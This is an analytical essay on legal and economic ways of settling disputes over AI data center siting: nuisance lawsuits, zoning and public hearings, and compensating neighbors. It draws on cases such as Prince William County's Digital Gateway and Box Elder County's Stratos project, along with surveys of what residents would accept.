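Neighbors have brought similar claims against the AI industry. In June 2026, three residents of Southaven, Mississippi, sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and SpaceX over gas turbines that power nearby data centers. They describe the noise as "omnipresent and inescapable", according to Reuters' *Musk’s xAI, SpaceX hit with class action over data center ‘nuisance’* (2026). They allege that the number of turbines grew from 3 to 57 in less than a year. The suit is before Judge Debra Brown in federal court, according to SuperTalk. In September, residents of southern Memphis filed a second suit over xAI's facilities, according to *Memphis Area Data Center Nuisance, Environmental Harm and Injuries Litigation* by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing them.

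The Southaven plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the affected area, a group that Mississippi Free Press puts at more than 10,000 people. One family can sue regardless of how many others suffer, but the total damages would grow with the number of people harmed. If a court found that 10,000 people had each lost $5,000, xAI would owe $50 million, enough to make a company consider moving or muffling its turbines.

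### Harm spread thinly

Nuisance law is poorly suited to the cost that affects the most people, higher electricity bills. Higher bills don't interfere with anyone's use of their land, and they are hard to trace to one data center. Courts also generally won't second-guess electricity rates that a regulator has approved. Plaintiffs mention their bills anyway, though these are probably the weakest parts of their cases. Shadden reports paying $100 to $200 more a month, and Lieff Cabraser lists energy costs among the Southaven residents' complaints.

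Bergan faced a similar problem in *Boomer*, where he thought air pollution across the Hudson Valley was too large a matter for one private lawsuit and should be left to governments. His answer also applies to electricity rates, which utility commissions already oversee. This limits what nuisance law can do, but it is no reason to deny a claim to a family living next to a data center's fans.

### Suing after the building is up

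Microsoft's data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, opened in June 2026, and neighbors sued over its noise in late July. Theirs was one of at least six lawsuits over data center noise in the first eight months of the year, according to Freedman's *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (2026). More have followed. In December, families in Vineland, New Jersey, sued Microsoft and other companies over a site that they say has 62 gas generators, according to EconoTimes' *Families Sue Microsoft Over Alleged Noise at New Jersey Data Center* (2026). TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center* (2026) reports that two earlier suits over the site had named only its owner.

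A court can forbid a nuisance before anyone builds it, but judges usually want strong proof that the harm is coming, and it is hard to prove how loud an unbuilt data center will be. Waiting favors the operator. Moving the fans to the far side of a site costs little before construction, but once the company has spent $45 million, as in *Boomer*, a judge has to weigh that investment against the harm. Jasen thought this unfair because the cement company had known about its neighbors when it started production.

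The usual reply is that a developer who expects to pay for noise will buy quieter equipment from the start, so nuisance law can prevent harm even at sites where nobody sues. This is plausible for large companies with good lawyers, but only if they believe they will have to pay, and soon enough to matter. By May 2026, the Granbury homeowners had been in court for 19 months without a decision on the noise, even with a nonprofit's lawyers. Rules made before construction, such as zoning, don't depend on neighbors having the money and patience to sue.

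### What a house price leaves out

Courts often measure permanent damage by how much value the plaintiff's property has lost. This works fairly well when the owner values the house about as much as a buyer would. It can also capture large losses. Shadden's property taxes, for example, fell by half after an appraiser agreed that her land had lost significant value.

It works less well for Geraldine Lathers, who is 74 and lives in a mobile home down the road from the mine. She told The Texas Tribune that her great-grandchildren used to come for Sunday barbecues and now visit less because of the noise. If the mine lowered all nearby property values by 10%, the owner of a $600,000 ranch would get $60,000 and the owner of a $40,000 mobile home would get $4,000, even if both had lost the same amount of sleep and company. Tenants may get even less. Awards that are too low also lead to bad decisions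 about what to build. In the invented town, if the court awards $100 each to opponents who each lose $200, the project goes ahead and total welfare falls by $20,000.

Courts can also award money for discomfort and ill health, and the federal plaintiffs in Granbury are asking for more than $1 million partly on those grounds. This again gives people a reason to exaggerate, but a trial can deal with exaggeration better than a ballot or a public hearing can. MARA has publicized Airbnb reviews that praise Lakey's home as quiet and an email in which his daughter wrote that her parents were overstating the problem. At a trial, the company's lawyer could question Lakey under oath about both, he could explain them, and a jury could decide whom to believe.

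The homeowners in the state case have asked for an injunction and no money, arguing that damages can't make up for what they have lost. Even if they win, a judge who follows *Boomer* could let the mine keep running as long as its owner pays them damages.

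## The case for deciding by plan and public hearing: zoning

Nuisance suits usually come after construction. Local governments use zoning to decide beforehand which land uses can go next to each other. Most start with a comprehensive plan, a long-term statement of what belongs where, and then adopt a zoning map with binding rules for each district. Elected officials can change the map, but only after public notice and a hearing.

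Defenders of this system point out that the officials answer to the whole county, including people who would share the tax revenue and people who would hear the data center's fans. The officials can also attach conditions to an approval, which voters can't do in a yes-or-no vote. And a plan lets a family find out what might be built next door before buying a house.

### Why courts leave the weighing to officials

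The US Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926). Euclid, a suburb of Cleveland, had barred industry from part of Ambler Realty's 68 acres. Ambler said the land was worth about $10,000 an acre for industry but only $2,500 for homes. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, borrowed from nuisance law, in which a nuisance may be "merely a right thing in the wrong place". But the village didn't have to prove that a factory on Ambler's land would be a nuisance. It needed only a reason that wasn't clearly arbitrary, and judges would accept its decision if that reason was "fairly debatable".

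This standard protects approvals as well as refusals. In the invented town, the board could cite noise to reject the data center or tax revenue to approve it. Either decision would probably survive in court, whether the opponents lose $100 each or $200. So the officials weigh the gains and losses, and judges mostly don't check the result.

Sutherland allowed that the general public's interest might sometimes outweigh a municipality's so heavily that the municipality could not stand in the way. A developer could argue that AI is such a case, but Sutherland gave no test for identifying one, and most overrides of local zoning have come from state legislatures.

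### Four routes to approval

The approval a data center needs depends on the zoning district where it would be built. The details vary by state, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Route | Who decides | On what criteria | Is public opposition alone a lawful ground for refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Planning staff, sometimes a planning commission | Whether the plans meet written standards, such as height limits | No |
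| Conditional or special use permit | A zoning board, planning commission or elected board | Standards in the ordinance, such as compatibility with nearby homes | Usually not |
| Variance (an exception to a rule) | A zoning board | Whether the rule causes hardship because of something unusual about the land | No |
| Rezoning | The elected board, after advice from the planning commission | The plan and the public welfare | Rarely on paper, but often enough in practice |

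When a board rules on a special use permit, it usually acts somewhat like a court and needs evidence that the project fails a standard in order to refuse it. The board can use a neighbor's noise measurements from a similar site, but not a neighbor's claim that nobody wants the data center. A rezoning is usually a legislative act, so the board has much more freedom. It can refuse because residents are angry if it also has a debatable land-use reason, which it nearly always does for a hyperscale data center.

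States draw this line in different places. Virginia's courts treat a special use permit from an elected board much like a rezoning, while Florida's require evidence even for rezoning a single site. Federal law also sets a limit. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a Texas city could not refuse a permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities because of neighbors' fears and dislike. Fear of a data center's constant hum is different because noise is an ordinary zoning concern.

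Neighbors have the least say over permitted uses, because there may be no hearing. Prince William County, Virginia, began allowing data centers as permitted uses in special districts in 2016. Its board voted unanimously in September 2026 to end these automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

### Extra weight for the people next door

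Zoning law has long given nearby owners more say than others, on the assumption that they have more at stake. Many states require a mailed notice to the owners of adjoining land, while everyone else has to rely on an advertisement.

Some states go further and let neighbors file a protest petition. In a Texas city, if the owners of at least 20% of the land within 200 feet of a proposed rezoning object in writing, the council can approve it only if three-quarters of all its members vote for it. On a seven-member council, that raises the votes needed from four to six. Texas raised the threshold to 60% in 2025 for some rezonings that allow more housing, but the 20% rule still applies to rezonings for data centers.

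A square 100-acre site has about 41 acres of surrounding land within 200 feet of its edge, so the owners of just over 8 acres could trigger the rule. Like any supermajority rule, it breaks May's neutrality condition. It also breaks anonymity, because the outcome depends on who objects.

The petition is a crude measure of intensity. It counts acres instead of people, so one farmer can outweigh 30 households. Tenants can't sign, and neither can someone half a mile away who hears the fans every night. The farmer with the most land along the boundary may also hope to sell to the same developer. Still, signing is easy, and owners can't exaggerate their objections, because an owner of two acres counts for two acres however angry she is.

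The petition makes approval harder without giving neighbors the final decision, which matters legally. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle rule that required a home for the elderly poor to get the consent of two-thirds of the owners within 400 feet. The justices objected that the neighbors could withhold consent for selfish or arbitrary reasons and no official could overrule them.

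### Referendums and moratoria

A city's voters as a whole can hold a veto over land-use changes, even though a few neighbors can't. Eastlake, Ohio, required 55% of voters to ratify any land-use change that its council approved. A developer won the council's approval to build apartments on eight acres zoned for light industry, then lost the vote. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the requirement by 6 to 3. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the people had kept this power for themselves, whereas in the Seattle case the city had delegated power to neighbors without standards. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that an owner who wants to change the use of one parcel deserves a decision on the merits, which a citywide vote doesn't provide.

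*Eastlake* settles only what the federal Constitution allows. States usually let voters overturn legislative decisions but not administrative ones, and local charters add further limits. A Maryland judge kept a Frederick County data center zone off the ballot because, under the county's charter, an ordinance is not a law subject to referendum, according to Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*.

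A local government that has no rules for data centers can also adopt a moratorium while it writes some. The leading federal case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), in which landowners around Lake Tahoe demanded compensation for a 32-month halt on building. The Supreme Court held that a temporary halt does not automatically entitle owners to payment, but suggested that any halt longer than a year deserves special skepticism. State law is often stricter. A California city's emergency moratorium expires after 45 days unless four-fifths of the council extends it, and can last two years at most. Virginia's courts have held that counties need the state's permission to stop accepting plans. Permanent bans are riskier in states such as Michigan and Pennsylvania, where a municipality may not exclude a legitimate use of land altogether. The developer in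 Saline Township relied on this rule.

### Prince William County: a plan, two hearings and faulty notices

In 1998 Prince William County set aside 117,000 acres as a "Rural Crescent" for farms, forest and houses on large lots. Jeffrey Jensen retired there in 2008, believing the area was protected. In late 2020, landowners approached members of the county board about selling their land to data center developers, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). Their idea became the Digital Gateway, a proposal for as many as 37 data centers, with about 22 million square feet of floor space, beside Manassas National Battlefield Park.

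The board first had to change the comprehensive plan. Its hearing on November 1, 2022 lasted more than 14 hours, and nearly 240 people spoke. The supervisors then voted 5–2 for a resolution prepared before the hearing began. Neighbors sued, arguing that the supervisors could not have considered the testimony because they were exhausted and voted immediately after hearing it.

The challengers lost in *Oak Valley Homeowners Association, Inc. v. Prince William County Board of Supervisors*. Raphael (2025) wrote for the Virginia Court of Appeals that state law requires notice and a hearing but doesn't require board members to "listen to and consider" the comments. He assumed for the sake of argument that the members hadn't done so. The state's Supreme Court declined to take the case.

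A judge probably could not have enforced such a duty without questioning supervisors about what individual speakers said. But the ruling weakens the case for deciding by public hearing. Virginia law guarantees opponents a chance to speak, but if officials ignore them, their main remedy is the next election.

In Prince William, that election was already over when the board voted on the rezonings. Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board and supported the project, lost her party's primary in June 2023 to Deshundra Jefferson, who has opposed it in office (The Washington Times, 2025). Wheeler's term ran until the end of the year, and the board scheduled its hearing on the three rezonings, which covered 1,760 acres, for December 12.

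Both the county's staff and its planning commission recommended denial. The meeting lasted 27 hours, including more than 17 hours of public comment. The developers handed in revised proffers (promises that become binding if the board accepts them) in the early morning, while people were still waiting to speak, and staff said they had no time to vet the revisions properly. A motion to deny the rezonings failed 4–4. A motion to approve them passed 4–3 with one abstention, and Wheeler cast the deciding vote. Under a Texas-style protest petition, approval would have required six of the eight votes.

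Wheeler had a reason that a court would call debatable. She wanted the county to depend less on taxing homes, and says the county's projected revenue from data centers rose from about $65 million in the 2020 budget to about $550 million in the 2027 one. The Digital Gateway's developers projected another $500 million in local taxes over two decades, according to Virginia Business' *Digital Gateway opponents score legal win* (2025), which is $25 million a year, or roughly $50 a year for each of the county's nearly 500,000 residents. A supervisor could honestly conclude that this small gain for everyone outweighed a large loss for people near the site. But nobody at the meeting had good figures for those losses. Supervisor Robert Weir apologized to nearby neighborhoods because no one had studied how the noise would affect them, although the developers had studied the view from the battlefield.

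Neighbors sued again, and this time they won because the county had not properly advertised the hearing. State law and the county's own ordinance required two newspaper notices at least six days apart, the second at least five days before the hearing, and the public had to be able to read the proposed ordinances when the notices appeared. The clerk asked *The Washington Post* to run the first notice on November 28 but missed the deadline for confirming it. The notices ran instead on December 2, 5 and 9. The first two appeared before the draft ordinances were available on December 7, and the last appeared three days before the hearing. Raphael (2026), in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*, held that the rezonings were void from the start. They would have been invalid even if the clerk had confirmed the first notice on time, because that notice and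 the one planned for December 5 would still have appeared before the drafts were available.

To bring the case, plaintiffs had to have property close to the site and face a harm different from the general public's. The court was receptive to personal harms. Gabrielle Pyle, who lives about 1,650 feet from the largest rezoning, testified that her autistic son is extremely sensitive to noise and might no longer be able to swim in the family's pool. Jose Medina worried about his polo horses. In a nuisance suit, the ordinary-person test might have excluded some of these harms. Here they helped the neighbors get into court, but how much the neighbors stood to lose did not affect the outcome. Raphael wrote that the court was taking no side in the debate over data centers.

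The ruling did suit the case for elected officials in one way, because any new vote would have gone to a board without Wheeler. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, told Northern Virginia Magazine that the new board would not have approved the project. Her organization had backed the neighbors in court, but later votes support her view. Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026) reports that QTS, the last developer still appealing, ended the project on July 2, 2026. Five days later, the board unanimously refused to change the plan for another campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). The 2022 plan amendment for the Digital Gateway land still stands, so a developer could apply again.

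### Box Elder County: approval without a plan

When the Stratos project arrived in spring 2026, Box Elder County, Utah, had no rules for data centers, and large parts of the county had no zoning at all. The investor Kevin O'Leary wanted to build on about 40,000 acres with the support of the Military Installation Development Authority, a state agency that promotes development with a military element. Carlisle (2026), in *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center before public was told*, reports that the commissioners discussed the project twice before residents heard about it. In May, facing a hostile crowd, they unanimously passed the two resolutions the project needed.

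Commissioner Lee Perry says that without zoning, the commission had little power to stop Stratos. That may be partly true, but it's also convenient for him to say, and the project did need the commissioners' votes. Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, lost their primaries in June. The same month, the commission adopted a 180-day moratorium on other data centers. On December 2, it banned data centers that need at least 10 megawatts or 10 acre-feet of water a year from the county's unincorporated areas and zoned the unzoned land, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. The ban doesn't apply to Stratos, which might use 1,000 acre-feet a year, a hundred times the new limit.

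Residents also tried to force a referendum, but the county rejected their petitions. Their appeal depends on whether the approvals were "administrative" and whether state law makes them "irrevocable" (Banta, 2026, *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*). The appeal was still before a judge in September. If the residents lose, the approvals will stand even though two commissioners will have lost their seats over them.

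Elections therefore give officials a reason to listen, but they are a poor way to correct a particular mistake. Wheeler had already lost when she cast her vote, so she had nothing to fear from voters. Perry and Bingham may have underestimated the anger, or expected it to fade by June. A county that makes its plan before any developer arrives avoids some of these problems, because nobody yet knows whose farm will be worth millions. Prince William's experience suggests the advantage lasts only until a majority of the board wants to change the plan.

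### Who comes to the hearing

About one in 2,000 Prince William residents spoke at the 2022 hearing. If they were unlike other residents, listening to them might have misled officials.

The best evidence on whether public hearings reflect public opinion comes from disputes over housing. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), the political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick used the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston to match speakers to voter records. Speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, homeowners and longtime residents. About 63% of them opposed the housing under discussion, and only about 15% supported it. Yet in 2010, 58% of Massachusetts voters chose to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. The comparison isn't exact, because people can favor housing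 in general but oppose a project near their home. But it suggests that a commissioner who judged public opinion by the speakers could have mistaken majority support for majority opposition.

The side that dominates hearings on data centers is probably also the majority in town. When whole towns voted in 2026, nearly all of them backed that side. But hearings and messages to officials may exaggerate the margin. Messages to the mayor of Matthews ran 999 to one, while even Wilmington's lopsided vote was only about 80–20. An official who treated such messages as a measure of the town's opinion would greatly overestimate how strongly supporters had to feel to outweigh opponents.

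A good reply to the complaint that crowds at hearings are unrepresentative is that hearings are meant to show officials who cares most, not to poll the public. People who barely care won't wait until 3 a.m. to speak for a few minutes. On this view, people who do wait show how strongly they care in a way that they couldn't through talk alone.

Hearings can miss people with a lot at stake because attending is much harder for some than for others. Suppose an evening at a hearing is a $15 inconvenience for a retiree but costs a nurse $150 because she misses a shift. Each thinks that speaking has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the result. The retiree will go if he stands to lose more than $1,500, but the nurse will go only if she stands to lose more than $15,000. If the data center would cost him $2,000 and her $10,000, the board hears only from him. The board can treat attendance as decent evidence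 that a person has a lot at stake, but it can infer very little from someone's absence. Distant AI users are an extreme case, since hardly any would give up an evening over one site even if they knew about the hearing.

Making meetings easier to attend hasn't helped as much as one might hope. In *Still Muted* (2022), Einstein, Glick, Palmer and Luisa Godinez Puig studied meetings that moved online during the pandemic. The people who spoke were about as unrepresentative as before and just as opposed to new housing. The time it takes to attend may matter less than knowing about the meeting and feeling entitled to speak.

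Officials can make better use of a hearing if they pay less attention to the size of the crowd and more to the specific facts speakers raise. The neighbors of the Digital Gateway had facts that the county lacked, such as which families depended on wells and who was at home all day with children. One speaker can tell a board about a well, and the board can then send someone to test it. In Prince William, testing would have meant postponing the vote. Weir proposed a postponement at the start of the December meeting because of the faulty notice, but his colleagues voted him down, 5–3.

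## The case for paying those who bear the costs

If the Digital Gateway had gone ahead, Prince William County would have collected millions of dollars in taxes, but the families nearest the site would have had no special claim to the money. On another view of siting disputes, people who want a facility should show how much they want it by compensating those who oppose it.

In the invented town, the 300 supporters can cover the opponents' $70,000 in losses for about $233 each. That leaves each supporter $167 ahead, and no opponent ends up worse off. If each opponent loses $200 instead, the bill is about $467 per supporter, which is more than the $400 each gains, so they would rather drop the project. Supporters have no reason to exaggerate how much they want the project, because they have to pay, but opponents have a reason to exaggerate their losses, because they get the money.

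Payment also gives distant AI users a practical way to take part. In the region where a million users would each gain $3 from a site and 1,000 neighbors would each lose $2,000, the neighbors' losses come to $2 per user. The AI company could add $2 to its price and pay the neighbors, and each user would still be $1 better off. If users gained only $1 each, the company couldn't raise its price enough to cover the payments.

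### Coase's rancher and farmer

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that when A harms B, restraining A to protect B harms A. He therefore thought the problem was to avoid the more serious harm, not simply to restrain A. Blocking a data center to protect its neighbors from noise, for example, harms its owner and users.

In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, the third steer costs him $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it means turning down $3. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him, so the law affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

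Bargaining can also lead to a cheaper arrangement than paying for damage. Suppose a farmer spends $10 growing a crop worth $12, and a rancher's cattle destroy $3 of it, which the rancher has to pay for. The rancher could offer the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted. The farmer would accept, since the profit on the crop is only $2, and the rancher would save 50 cents. Similarly, a developer might do better to buy the ten nearest houses than to compensate their owners for years of noise.

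Arguing that the developer should pay, rather than the neighbors, takes a further reason, such as that the neighbors were there first. In practice, local law often determines who would have to pay. When a project needs a rezoning, the residents' elected board can refuse it, so the developer has a reason to offer residents compensation in return for approval. Where data centers are a permitted use, the residents would have to pay the developer not to build.

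Coase also called it "very unrealistic" to assume that bargaining is free. People have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He thought government regulation was most likely to help where many people are involved, as with factory smoke. A data center with 700 unhappy neighbors is more like the factory than the ranch. Developers therefore usually negotiate with a local government, which saves them 700 contracts but leaves officials to judge what the residents' losses are worth.

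### Winners who could pay and winners who do

Many economists use a weaker test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939. A project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay. This test gives the same answer as total welfare. The invented town's data center therefore passes when opponents lose $100 each, even though 700 people end up $100 worse off if nobody pays them.

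Defenders of the test reply that governments make many decisions, so people who lose from one will gain from another. That is plausible for road repairs around a city but less so for data centers, because the biggest operators like to expand their existing campuses, so the same neighbors may lose several times.

The result of the test can also depend on whether the data center has already been built. The retired farmer could pay at most $500 to keep a data center away but would want $50,000 to live next to one. Suppose the developer would gain $10,000 by building there. Building on the empty field fails the test because the developer's gain wouldn't cover the $50,000. But once the data center is built, removing it fails too, because the farmer's $500 wouldn't cover the developer's $10,000 loss.

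Actual payment has this problem too, since someone still has to decide who needs whose permission. But a farmer who takes $50,000 has agreed to the deal, while an official who declares that the farmer could be compensated is only guessing what he would accept. Damages awarded by a court are also actual payments, though the court sets the price, usually after construction.

### What residents say they would take

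Researchers at the University of Virginia tried to find out how much it would cost to buy residents' support. For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), they surveyed more than 3,200 American adults, about two-thirds of whom opposed a data center in their area. They asked the 2,642 who did not support one, including people with no opinion, to imagine a company negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for all residents. The survey then asked how large the rebate would have to be before they were "willing to say" they supported the project.

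The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would want more than $1 million. The researchers calculate that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies about 24,000 residents. The largest developers could probably afford it. The total is about half a percent of the $50 billion maximum in one of the bond ordinances that Clarksville, Arkansas, voted on.

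Such a payment could win a majority without winning everyone's consent. About 17% of respondents already supported a local data center. A $10,000 rebate would persuade half of the rest, bringing support to about 59%. In a county of 24,000 people, if the same shares held, roughly 9,900 would receive the money and still not support the project. Around 4,400 of them would have asked for more than $1 million to support it. About $42 million would go to people who would have supported the project without a rebate. A developer that cared only about winning a referendum could offer less than $10,000, because it would need to persuade only two in five of the non-supporters.

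The price also rises with income. The median was $10,000 for people in households earning less than $75,000, $25,000 for those earning $75,000 to $150,000, and $50,000 for those earning more. A dollar matters less to richer residents, so these figures don't show that they dislike data centers five times as much. Still, a developer who has to buy consent will save money by building near poorer people. A defender of compensation could reply that a poor town may need the money more and is free to refuse it, which is reasonable if the town has other ways to pay for its schools.

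### Refusals and imaginary money

Some of the enormous prices are probably protest answers, in which people reject the question instead of valuing their loss. A resident who thinks no company should be able to buy its way into town might ask for a billion dollars to express that objection. Analysts who drop such answers treat her as if she had no view, but keeping them can let a few people outweigh everyone else in the total.

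The institute doesn't explain how it treated refusals when calculating its median. An unsigned analysis notebook, *Data Center Public Sentiment*, gives some idea of how much this matters. It appears to use an early batch of 2,523 responses from the same survey. Naming a price was optional and the analysts excluded blanks, but the counts imply that only 28 people skipped the question. One strong opponent entered −$1, and someone else entered a 1 followed by 308 zeros.

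| Prices included | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All | $5,000 | Meaningless |
| $1 billion or less | $2,500 | About $21 million |
| $1 million or less | $1,000 | About $98,000 |

These figures count every supporter as asking for $0, which lowers the medians. The counts imply that the median among non-supporters alone was at least $5,000, even excluding prices above $1 million. So if this is the same survey, the published $10,000 is probably a roughly accurate summary of people's answers, however the institute handled refusals. But total welfare depends on the average loss, which here changes more than two-hundredfold with the choice of cutoff, so an official couldn't use it to decide whether a project's gains outweigh its losses.

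Nobody in the survey received a rebate, either. Respondents had no particular site in mind and didn't know how far away it would be or how loud. Some may have named a high price because they expected to bargain. *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?* (Simora, Frondel and Vance, 2018) cites several studies in which people overstated the minimum they would accept when the money was hypothetical, so the real price might be lower. But some people who said $10,000 would be enough might want more if they actually had to live beside the fans for twenty years.

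### When an offer lowers support

Offering money can also reduce support for a project. The best-known evidence comes from a 1997 study by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, who asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. In one survey of 305 people, 50.8% said yes, but only 24.6% did when the question included compensation. In another survey, of 206 people, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post on the study. Larger offers did not produce more acceptance than smaller ones.

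Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is that payment crowds out civic duty. Simora and colleagues express the idea as a formula for what a resident gets from giving a project an amount of support *s*:

*p*(*s*) × (*b* − *e* + *r*) + *m*(*s*, *r*) − *c*(*s*).

Here *p* is the chance that the project goes ahead, which rises with support, *b* is the resident's benefit from it, *e* is the harm, *r* is the payment, *m* is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and *c* is the effort of supporting the project. A larger payment makes approval more attractive, but it may also reduce *m* by making support feel less like a public service. If the loss of satisfaction is the stronger effect, the resident supports the project less, even though she would be glad to have the money.

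Simora and colleagues tested this by asking 6,568 German households to vote in an imaginary referendum on a power line in their neighborhood. The researchers randomly assigned each household to be offered nothing, an annual payment that its community would have to spend on conservation, or an annual payment to each household.

| Offer | Share voting for the power line |
|---|---|
| None | 66.8% |
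| Community payment of €100 to €500 per household | 65.5% |
| €100 to each household | 62.0% |
| €250 to each household | 61.4% |
| €500 to each household | 64.4% |

Only the drops for the two smaller household payments were statistically significant. The researchers then left out city residents, who are unlikely to get a new power line nearby, and found no clear effect of any offer. So the evidence that payments reduce support is weakest among the people most likely to face the choice, though payments didn't clearly raise their support either. Among those who voted no after an offer, only 10% called the offer too low, while 37% took it as a sign that the line would do harm.

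The German drop of four or five percentage points is also much smaller than the Swiss one. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked the same people both versions of the question, and those people may have reacted to the sudden offer of money. Random assignment avoids that problem. Other studies are more favorable to compensation. Simora and colleagues cite one that found a small positive effect of community payments in most European Union countries, though not in Germany. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized experiment in which economic incentives reduced free riding, meaning that fewer people wanted nuclear power while refusing to live near its waste.

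The crowding-out explanation seems less worrying for American data centers than for Swiss nuclear waste. Half of the first Swiss group would have accepted the waste without payment, presumably because the country had to put it somewhere. Few Americans seem to think they have a duty to host a technology company's servers, so offering them money would destroy less goodwill. An offer could still alarm people, such as a resident who had never worried about her well until a company offered her $10,000.

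The form of the payment may matter as well as the amount. In a later experiment, summarized in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), the Virginia researchers tested which kinds of investment residents would prefer. They randomly assigned people to four conditions and measured their opinions before and after, so they could detect an offer that made someone more hostile, which the price survey couldn't. But a person may prefer one investment to another and still not want the data center.

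A third Virginia experiment suggests that no local investment can answer every objection. It compared reactions to data centers with reactions to warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The researchers concluded that people judge the other three on their own merits but treat a data center as a stand-in for the whole AI industry. If that is right, a new school won't satisfy someone whose complaint is that AI threatens her job.

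Timing could make an offer look less like a bribe. In Switzerland's current search for a nuclear waste repository site, the nuclear operators' association planned to begin compensation talks after Nördlich Lägern had been proposed, according to World Nuclear News' *Discussions due on proposed Swiss repository site*. With that order, residents know that the money didn't determine the choice, but they also have less bargaining power unless they can still refuse.

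### What developers offer

Tax revenue is usually the largest benefit. Loudoun County, Virginia, expects nearly $1.3 billion from its property tax on data center equipment in the budget year ending June 2027, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group. That is 40% of the county's general fund. Permanent jobs are a much smaller benefit. Each site in Virginia has about 50, half of them contract positions, according to a brief from George Mason University (2026).

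Developers also offer residents visible benefits. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes companies trying to gain entry to communities with offers that include cash, an animal shelter and a lazy river. Some developers put their promises in a community benefits agreement, a contract that commits them to particular investments and provides for enforcement.

In September 2026 Frederick County, Maryland, announced a $110 million community benefit agreement with Catellus, the main developer of a data center campus near Adamstown. County Executive Jessica Fitzwater said it would pay for investments in Adamstown and across the county and require sustainability measures, according to Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement* (2026). The package includes $30 million for an elementary school and a water reclamation system. Tom's Hardware's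 *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* ranks it as the country's largest. But the county has roughly 300,000 residents, so the package comes to about $370 per person, less than 4% of the median price in the Virginia survey.

Saline Township got much more per person. Its $14 million settlement comes to more than $6,000 for each of its 2,277 residents. But the township got that money after its board had voted no and the developer had sued, so the size of a payment is weak evidence of whether residents agreed to it.

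In *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean*, Howell (2026) interviewed people in Illinois who disagree about whether these agreements build trust or are empty promises. There is little evidence to settle the question. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) examines eight signed agreements and describes this as the first analysis of its kind. A promise to build a school by a certain date is much easier to check than a promise to be a good neighbor. A household that hears a data center's fans at night may also have to rely on the county to enforce a contract the household never signed.

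Companies have also made commitments on power costs. President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge asks technology companies to supply their own electricity so that residents' prices don't rise. In a poll by the Rainey Center, 56% of voters supported the pledge, but 61% wanted Congress to make it binding and only 15% thought a voluntary commitment was enough. Virginia's rules instead use contracts to commit large power users to minimum payments for 14 years, so that other customers don't have to pay for power plants and lines if a data center uses less electricity than planned.

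### Who gets the money

A payment to a local government doesn't necessarily reach the people who bear the costs. Suppose supporters in the invented town pay the full $70,000 into the town budget, and the town spends it on things that benefit all 1,000 residents equally. Each resident gets $70 worth, so every opponent is still $30 worse off. Similarly, half of Frederick's package could go to worthwhile projects that do nothing for a retired couple living next to the campus.

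Even a payment large enough to cover total losses can leave some people undercompensated if losses are uneven. The town's opponents might be ten people who lose $3,000 each and 690 who lose about $58 each. Total losses are still $70,000. A $100 check to every opponent would overpay the 690 and leave each of the ten $2,900 short. The town could pay more to people who live closer, but distance is only a rough guide to harm. It could also ask people how much they lose, but that would reward exaggeration.

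Some people get little or nothing from the deal. A family just across the county line may hear the data center's fans but get no share of its taxes. Tenants may see little of a property tax cut unless their landlords pass it on. But the owner who sells the land may make millions, and so may have the most to gain if officials settle for a small public payment.

Nondisclosure agreements often cover these negotiations too, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026) points out, and residents who don't know the proposed terms can't object to being left out of them. Frederick County residents also had no vote on the data center zone. The county executive may have struck a good bargain on their behalf, but a bargain between two organizations is weaker evidence of consent than Coase's farmer accepting the rancher's money.

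Local agreements are least suited to costs that spread across a power grid. No developer will negotiate with 65 million electricity customers, and a township has no reason to bargain for people in other states. A state legislature can compensate some of those customers by taxing data centers. From July 2026 to June 2028, Virginia is charging data centers 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and refunding anything it collects above $600 million a year. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. The $600 million comes to nearly $70 a year for each Virginian if the state spends it for everyone's benefit, but customers of the same grid in Ohio or New Jersey get none of it.

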